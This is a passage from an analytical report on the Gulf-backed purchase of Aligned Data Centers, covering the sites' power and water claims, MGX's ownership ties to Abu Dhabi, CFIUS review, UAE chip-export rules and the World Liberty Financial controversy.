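GE Vernova, which makes gas and wind turbines, agreed in March 2025 to help AIP with supply-chain planning and efficient power equipment. NextEra Energy, a large American electricity company, agreed to help expand supply for AI data centres. In BlackRock's announcement, NextEra's chief executive, John Ketchum, favoured renewables and battery storage, which are ready now, with gas and nuclear plants to follow. GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, named gas, nuclear and wind as power sources.

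Planning matters because a data centre earns no rent from computing until it has power. If AIP could order turbines for several sites at once, it might get them sooner or more cheaply than a single developer. But the announcement gave no capacity in megawatts, sites or dates, and the statement on the Aligned closing, sixteen months later, named no power project with either company. It is therefore impossible to tell whether the two companies will mainly add clean power or gas.

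### Electricity, emissions and household bills

Data centres used 4.4 percent of US electricity in 2023 and could use 6.7 to 12 percent by 2028, according to a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report cited by AIAIAI.FYI. Most US power still comes from fossil fuels, so this growth can raise emissions even when a data centre burns no fuel on site. The industry's average emissions fell from 328 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent per gigawatt-hour in 2020 to 229 tonnes in 2025, according to Data Center Post. At the 2025 rate, each gigawatt running at full load would cause about 2 million tonnes a year, and Aligned's 6.4 GW would cause nearly 13 million tonnes if the company finished all of it.

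Aligned Data Centers says on its home page that it matches its whole North American load with renewable energy. Matching usually means buying as much renewable power over a year as the sites consume, so a data centre can meet that standard and still draw on gas plants on a windless night. On its sustainability page, the company makes the stronger claim that renewable energy "powers" all its American operations, which is harder to defend.

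Efficient cooling reduces a site's electricity demand. Engineers measure it by power usage effectiveness, the total power a site uses divided by the power that reaches its computers. The average for data-centre providers improved from 1.44 in 2020 to 1.38 in 2025, while hyperscalers averaged about 1.21, Data Center Post reported. At 1.38, a site needs another 38 watts for cooling and other equipment for every 100 watts of computing. *Accelerating the growth of a market-leading data centre platform*, published by Aligned's former owner, Macquarie Asset Management, describes Aligned's cooling as significantly more energy-efficient than traditional systems, but the footnotes to that claim lead back to Aligned.

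Household electricity bills can rise when demand grows faster than supply. PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, holds auctions to pay power plants for being available in future years, and utilities pass the cost on to customers. Its auction for 2028/29 fell 6,831 MW short of what PJM needs for reliable supply, according to AIAIAI.FYI. PJM's territory includes Northern Virginia, Ohio and the Chicago area, where Aligned has sites. Aligned's effect on bills depends on how much data-centre capacity it adds there, whether it brings new power supply, and whether regulators make data centres pay for the power lines and plants built to serve them.

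Public opposition has become a risk for every developer. A Gallup survey in March 2026 found that 71 percent of American adults opposed AI data centres in their area. In an NBC exit poll in November, 56 percent of voters called data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, Data Center Dynamics reported. New York has imposed a one-year pause on building data centres that use 50 MW or more, according to ESG Dive. Aligned lists no sites there, but a similar rule elsewhere would apply to buildings like its planned 72 MW data centre in Glendale, Arizona.

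### Water claims and water records

Many data centres cool their computers by evaporating water, which uses the water up. Aligned Data Centers recirculates the same liquid in a closed loop and releases the heat without evaporation. The company said in *Protecting Regional Water Resources* (2025) that its cooling uses "near-zero" outside water and that its sites can run without relying on local supplies.

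Utility records from Utah seem inconsistent with that. The Salt Lake Tribune requested data from local water suppliers and published the results with Grist. From October 2024 to September 2025, Aligned used 80 million gallons in West Valley and 47.4 million in West Jordan. The total is slightly more than the 126 million gallons used by the National Security Agency's data centre in Bluffdale, which would meet the indoor needs of nearly 800 Utah households. Novva, another developer that uses closed-loop cooling, used 3 million gallons at its large West Jordan campus, two-thirds of it for landscaping.

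The West Valley figure equals about 219,000 gallons a day. Salt Lake City bars industries that use more than 200,000 gallons a day, but the limit does not apply in West Valley, which is outside the city.

The records do not show what Aligned used the water for. Some may have gone to older equipment, construction or landscaping, and without the sites' computing loads, nobody can calculate their water use per megawatt. But older equipment would not fully explain the gap, because Utah Business' *This data center doesn't need water* already described Aligned's cooling as waterless before the company opened its second site in the area. Aligned should publish water use for each site if it wants outsiders to accept its claims.

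Aligned's other figures are weaker evidence. On its sustainability page, the company advertises "190 %" less water use than an older data centre, which is impossible because water use cannot fall by more than 100 percent. It also expects its site in Perkins Township, Ohio, to use 99 percent less water than the industry that previously occupied the land, and its Glendale site to use over 73 percent less than the rose farm it replaced. These comparisons are useful to the towns, but they are projections and depend on how much water the previous occupant used.

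Defenders of data centres reply that the industry uses little water overall. It consumed about 0.2 percent of US freshwater in 2023, according to a document published by the Nevada Legislature. Ben Abbott, an ecologist at Brigham Young University, told the Tribune that Utah's lawns and farms use far more water than data centres, and that replacing alfalfa fields with data centres could save some.

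Annual totals can hide the strain on a water system, which must be able to meet demand on the hottest days. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) estimates that US data centres could need 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new water capacity through 2030 if they keep using water at the 2024 rate. New York City's whole supply averages about 1,000 million gallons a day. Closed-loop cooling avoids most of this demand but usually needs more electricity, according to KSL's *Closed-loop cooling systems save water but can be a drain on electricity*. Gas, coal and nuclear plants also use water for cooling, so some of the water saved at the data centre may be offset by extra use at power stations.

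Independent checks may remain rare. No federal rule requires data centres to report their water use or emissions, according to the consultancy BDO. Utah passed a reporting law in 2026, but it exempts large data centres that were running or under construction before 1 July, according to the Utah Division of Water Rights' *Large Data Center Water Use Reporting*. Aligned's West Valley and West Jordan sites were already using water in 2024, so the exemption should cover them.

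## Gulf ownership and US national security

### Who runs MGX

Abu Dhabi conceived MGX in 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, because it wanted a separate investment company for AI, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). When MGX launched in 2024, its founding partners were Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund owned by the emirate, and G42, an Abu Dhabi company that builds AI and cloud computing systems.

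Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs MGX, is also Deputy Ruler of Abu Dhabi and National Security Adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), as Quartz (2026) noted. He also chairs G42. In September 2025 he led a meeting where MGX's board reviewed and endorsed the company's large investments, according to The National's *Sheikh Tahnoon chairs MGX board meeting and reviews OpenAI and Altera deals* (2025). A senior foreign security official therefore oversees a company that owns part of a large American data-centre landlord.

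MGX also invests other people's money. In July 2026 it closed its first fund with $49 billion of commitments, $4 billion above target. According to 卜's *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资*, which retells a Bloomberg report, the investors include pension funds, and Abu Dhabi had never before raised outside money on this scale. Outside investors make it harder for MGX to sacrifice profit for state policy. But MGX has not said whether its Aligned stake is held by that fund or financed only by Abu Dhabi.

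### Why Abu Dhabi buys AI stakes

Profit is one obvious motive for MGX. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reported that MGX's stake in Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, showed an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on 19 November 2026, soon after Anthropic listed on Nasdaq. Abu Dhabi also wants income and influence that will outlast its oil, and it needs American chips and partners for its own AI industry.

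| Company | Business | MGX's involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI models | Co-led a $30 billion round, joined a $65 billion round, bought more at the listing |
| OpenAI | AI models | Co-led a $122 billion round |
| SpaceX | Rockets, AI models and computing capacity | Shareholder; earlier joined a $20 billion round for xAI |
| Databricks | Data and AI software | Joined a $5 billion round |
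| Isomorphic Labs | Drug discovery with AI | Joined rounds of $2.1 billion and $5 billion |
| Aligned | Data centres in the Americas | Part-owner |
| Vantage | Data centres | Minority stake |
| Campus AI | Planned data centres in France, up to 3 GW | Partner of Mistral and the state bank Bpifrance |

The sums are for whole funding rounds, so MGX itself paid less. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target*, the first fund has also invested in TikTok, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and Khazna, a UAE data-centre company.

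### MGX's two stakes in Aligned

MGX has one stake in Aligned through AIP and another in its own name. A person familiar with the sale told The Information that MGX would be Aligned's biggest shareholder. Bloomberg's *BlackRock’s GIP Buys Aligned Data Centers in $40 Billion Bet* (2025) said GIP led the buyers. Both can be true, because one investor may lead a purchase while another puts in the most money.

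An investor in a fund normally leaves decisions about the fund's companies to the manager, while a large direct shareholder often negotiates a board seat and a veto over major decisions. MGX had its own lawyers for the purchase of Aligned Data Centers, according to Skadden's *MGX and Consortium Close Acquisition of Aligned Data Centers*. The security significance of MGX's investment depends more on whether it obtained board or veto rights than on the size of its stake, but the buyers have not disclosed whether it did.

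### Access to sites and priority for space

The most direct fear is that a foreign state could enter the data centres or obtain the data inside them. Aligned cannot read its tenants' data, and a shareholder would also need Aligned to admit its staff or share information. A board member could more easily obtain tenants' names, floor plans and expansion plans, from which an intelligence service could learn who was building computing capacity, how much and where.

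In the worst case, a shareholder could arrange the hiring of a contractor who then tampers with equipment. Tenants' own locks and encryption reduce that risk but do not remove it. The buyers' promise of "operational independence" for Aligned would also help if it limited what MGX can see.

MGX might also try to influence which companies get data-centre space. It has stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, so it has a reason to favour them over developers in which it has no stake. The three compete with each other, so favouring only one would be awkward. In France, MGX has openly accepted preferential access for one developer, Mistral, which will have priority use of Campus AI's computing capacity.

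MGX would probably need the support of Aligned's other owners to favour a particular tenant there, and they want the highest rent from the safest tenant. Its stake in Vantage, a landlord central to OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project, could add to its influence if it has a say there too. Such favouritism is mainly a competition problem, but it would become a security problem if a government agency or defence contractor needed scarce space and lost it to a company MGX preferred.

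### G42 and China

American worries about technology reaching China through Abu Dhabi grew out of G42's past business. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on G42, citing links with Huawei and other Chinese companies. G42 rejected the allegations and said it was replacing Chinese equipment and selling its stakes in Chinese companies.

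Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 that April, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. In a binding agreement, the two companies gave the US and UAE governments assurances about the secure and responsible use of AI. They do not appear to have published its full text. The assurances concern G42's use of American technology and do not cover MGX's investments. Through its investment, Microsoft, which founded AIP with MGX, also owns part of G42, one of MGX's founding partners.

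The US government has since become more willing to trust G42 with advanced chips. It approved exports to the company in November 2025, according to Hit 96.7's *G42 receives US approval for advanced AI chip exports*. In July 2026 it let G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 receive the chips without individual licences. That permission expires on 6 April 2027 unless the government renews it, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*.

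The China concern is much weaker for Aligned. Its tenants own the chips, and a shareholder in the landlord has no right to remove them. A Chinese company could try to rent computing power over the internet, but the cloud company that occupies the building would decide whether to accept that customer. MGX could perhaps pass on building designs or operating methods, but those are worth far less than advanced chips, and Aligned's cooling patents are already public.

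### How CFIUS works

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of government departments, led by the Treasury, that can examine a foreign purchase for risks to national security. It has jurisdiction if a foreign investor gains control of a US business. Even a large minority shareholder has control if it can decide important matters, such as selling major assets or dismissing executives.

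CFIUS can also review some stakes that fall short of control. The business must deal with critical technology, certain critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The investor must also gain a board or observer seat, a role in substantive decisions, or access to non-public technical information, according to Compute Law Blog's *CFIUS and foreign investment review for AI data center deals*. The blog argues that AI data centres routinely meet the criteria. That is less certain for Aligned, which provides buildings while its tenants own the computers. If MGX has control, CFIUS can review the deal even if these criteria are not met.

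A passive investor has none of these powers and does not intend to acquire them. The rules exempt a purely passive holding of 10 percent or less of the votes. They also exempt foreign investors in a fund with an American manager, provided the investors do not control the fund or get sensitive information through it. MGX's interest through AIP might qualify, but its direct stake needs a separate assessment. If the three named buyers were Aligned's only shareholders, the largest would own more than a third. But GIP and AIP may have spread their stakes over several funds, so MGX could be the largest shareholder with less than a third.

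Most filings are voluntary, but an investor in which a foreign government holds at least 49 percent must file before it acquires 25 percent or more of the votes in a business in one of the sensitive categories. It is unclear whether MGX and Aligned meet those tests.

After a filing, CFIUS normally has 45 days for a review and up to 45 more for an investigation. It can approve a purchase, attach conditions or refer the purchase to the president, who can block it. For a data-centre landlord, the conditions might keep the foreign owner's staff off the sites, deny the owner access to tenants' information and reserve security posts for US citizens. The government can also demand a golden share, which carries veto rights over specified decisions, as it did when a Japanese company bought U.S. Steel. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) called this a significant development in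 the conditions CFIUS is publicly known to have used.

The president can undo a purchase long after it closes. In June 2022 a company with mostly Chinese owners bought land for cryptocurrency mining within a mile of a nuclear missile base in Wyoming. In May 2024 President Biden ordered it to sell the land. In February 2026 the Justice Department sued two Chinese companies that were under orders to give up Jupiter Systems, an American business. The department called this the first federal court case of its kind.

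### Whether CFIUS reviewed the Aligned purchase

Neither the government nor the buyers have said whether CFIUS reviewed the purchase. Kirkland & Ellis did not say which regulators had to approve the sale, and Aligned Data Centers did not mention CFIUS when it announced that the sale had closed.

Other evidence is little help. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on Completed US$40 Billion Sale of Aligned Data Centers* (2026) lists the work of the seller's lawyers, including on US antitrust law and foreign-investment rules outside the United States. It does not mention CFIUS, but such lists are often incomplete. BNamericas' *Brazil greenlights US$40bn Aligned Data Centers deal* (2026) reported Brazil's January 2026 approval, but that approval does not show what Washington decided.

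US law makes CFIUS filings confidential, though the parties may disclose the result. The committee may have approved the purchase, with or without conditions, or the buyers may have decided they did not need to file. The purchase could have closed in either case. If CFIUS never reviewed it, the committee could still do so. If CFIUS did approve it, any limits on MGX would probably be in a confidential agreement, so tenants might not know what protection they had.

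### Faster reviews for trusted investors

The Treasury plans to vet some frequent foreign investors in advance so that CFIUS can review their later purchases faster. *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that a US official expects the programme to start in 2027, too late for the Aligned acquisition. MGX might apply, since it buys often and has close government ties, but it is not certain to be admitted.

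Advance vetting saves time because officials do not have to study the same owners for every purchase. It is less useful for judging the asset being bought, because an investor that is harmless as a small shareholder in a software company could pose a risk as the main owner of data centres near military sites.

Looser US export controls have already reduced compulsory CFIUS filings for UAE investors, according to Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026). Some filings are compulsory only if the target's technology would need an export licence to reach the investor. The change took effect on 10 July 2026, 11 days before the Aligned purchase closed, but it probably made no difference to that deal because compulsory filings are due at least 30 days before closing. CFIUS can still review a purchase that no longer requires a filing.

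### Investment promises and leverage over Washington

CFIUS is less suited to the fourth concern, that large investments give Abu Dhabi leverage over American policy. A part-owner cannot move a data centre abroad, and selling its shares would only bring in another owner. Abu Dhabi's leverage comes from future investment, which it can offer in return for chips, weapons or political support, or hint that it will take elsewhere.

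The US government has openly bargained with the UAE over chip exports and investment. Under a framework the two countries signed in May 2025, the UAE promised to match its own AI projects with investment in American AI infrastructure. It reaffirmed that promise when the Commerce Department allowed licence-free chip exports to the UAE government and certain companies, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). Unlike G42, MGX still needs licences, but the bureau, which runs export controls, promised to look favourably on applications for chips and servers that involve MGX in the UAE.

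The July rule covers exports to the UAE and gives MGX no new rights at Aligned. The promise of matching investment is the clearest link between the exports and Gulf ownership, since a stake in Aligned could count towards it. Neither government appears to have published a list of qualifying investments. The UAE also says its wider plan to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States is ahead of its first-year targets. EconoTimes' *UAE Says $1.4 Trillion U.S. Investment Plan Is Ahead of First-Year Targets* (2026) noted that the UAE's ambassador gave neither the targets nor an itemised total.

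Senior US officials handle foreign investment and chip exports together. In June 2026 Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the head of Mubadala, met Vice President JD Vance, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to discuss the two countries' AI partnership, according to Emirates 24|7's *UAE, US deepen investment in key sectors* (2026). Bessent's department leads CFIUS, and Lutnick's controls chip exports. There is no public sign that they discussed Aligned, but the same officials can offer concessions in one area in return for money in another.

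### The dispute over World Liberty

The sharpest political criticism of MGX concerns its business with World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company affiliated with President Trump's family. MGX paid for a $2 billion investment in Binance with World Liberty's stablecoin, USD1, a digital token meant to keep a value of one dollar. The issuer of a stablecoin can invest the dollars behind it and keep the interest. At 4 percent, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year until holders redeemed the tokens.

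Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called the July export rule "corrupt", according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC story. She said that Tahnoon, the royal behind G42 and MGX, had secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty, and that Trump had made $263 million in connection with the deal. She asked Lutnick to testify, and she and other Senate Democrats called for hearings on whether UAE money had influenced decisions on chips and arms sales.

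World Liberty has said Trump had no part in selling the stake. Trump told reporters in February 2026 that he did not know about it and that his sons were handling the business. According to Baker McKenzie, the Commerce Department justified the rule by citing the UAE's military partnership with the United States, its efforts to protect sensitive technology and the two countries' commercial ties.

CNBC found no evidence in the rule that the World Liberty dealings had influenced it. This is weak reassurance, because officials would be unlikely to record such a motive in a published regulation. But the timing and the payments do not prove a quid pro quo. Hearings with access to internal messages could provide better evidence.

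Warren's criticism was about chip exports, not AIP or Aligned. It still matters for the fund because the president makes the final decision on whether to block a foreign purchase. If the buyer's chairman is also a business partner of the president's family, the public has more reason to want an explanation of any decision, and CFIUS's secrecy makes that hard to get.

### The case for Gulf money

Supporters of Gulf investment argue that it strengthens the United States. When BlackRock and its partners launched the fund, Smith said it would improve national competitiveness and security. A data centre in Texas is subject to American courts, inspectors and sanctions. In a serious dispute, Washington could freeze MGX's shares, but it would have much less control over chips in Abu Dhabi. Large holdings in America also give the UAE more to lose from helping China.

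The argument is stronger for new construction than for the purchase of an existing company like Aligned. Such a purchase can still help indirectly if the sellers invest the proceeds in new projects.

In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba* (2026), the UAE's ambassador in Washington called his country one of America's most steadfast allies. He pointed out that it has been a Major Defense Partner since 2024, a status only one other country holds. An alliance makes hostile action less likely, but limits on access are still needed because allies also spy on each other and their interests change.

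The 2026 war with Iran improved the UAE's position in Washington. The Commerce Department cited the UAE's support for the American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, when it eased the export rules. The war's effect on Gulf investment in AI is less clear. MGX closed its fund above target four months after the fighting began, though some investors may have committed earlier. The war may also have made American data centres more attractive than sites within range of Iranian missiles, but MGX has not given that as a reason for buying them.
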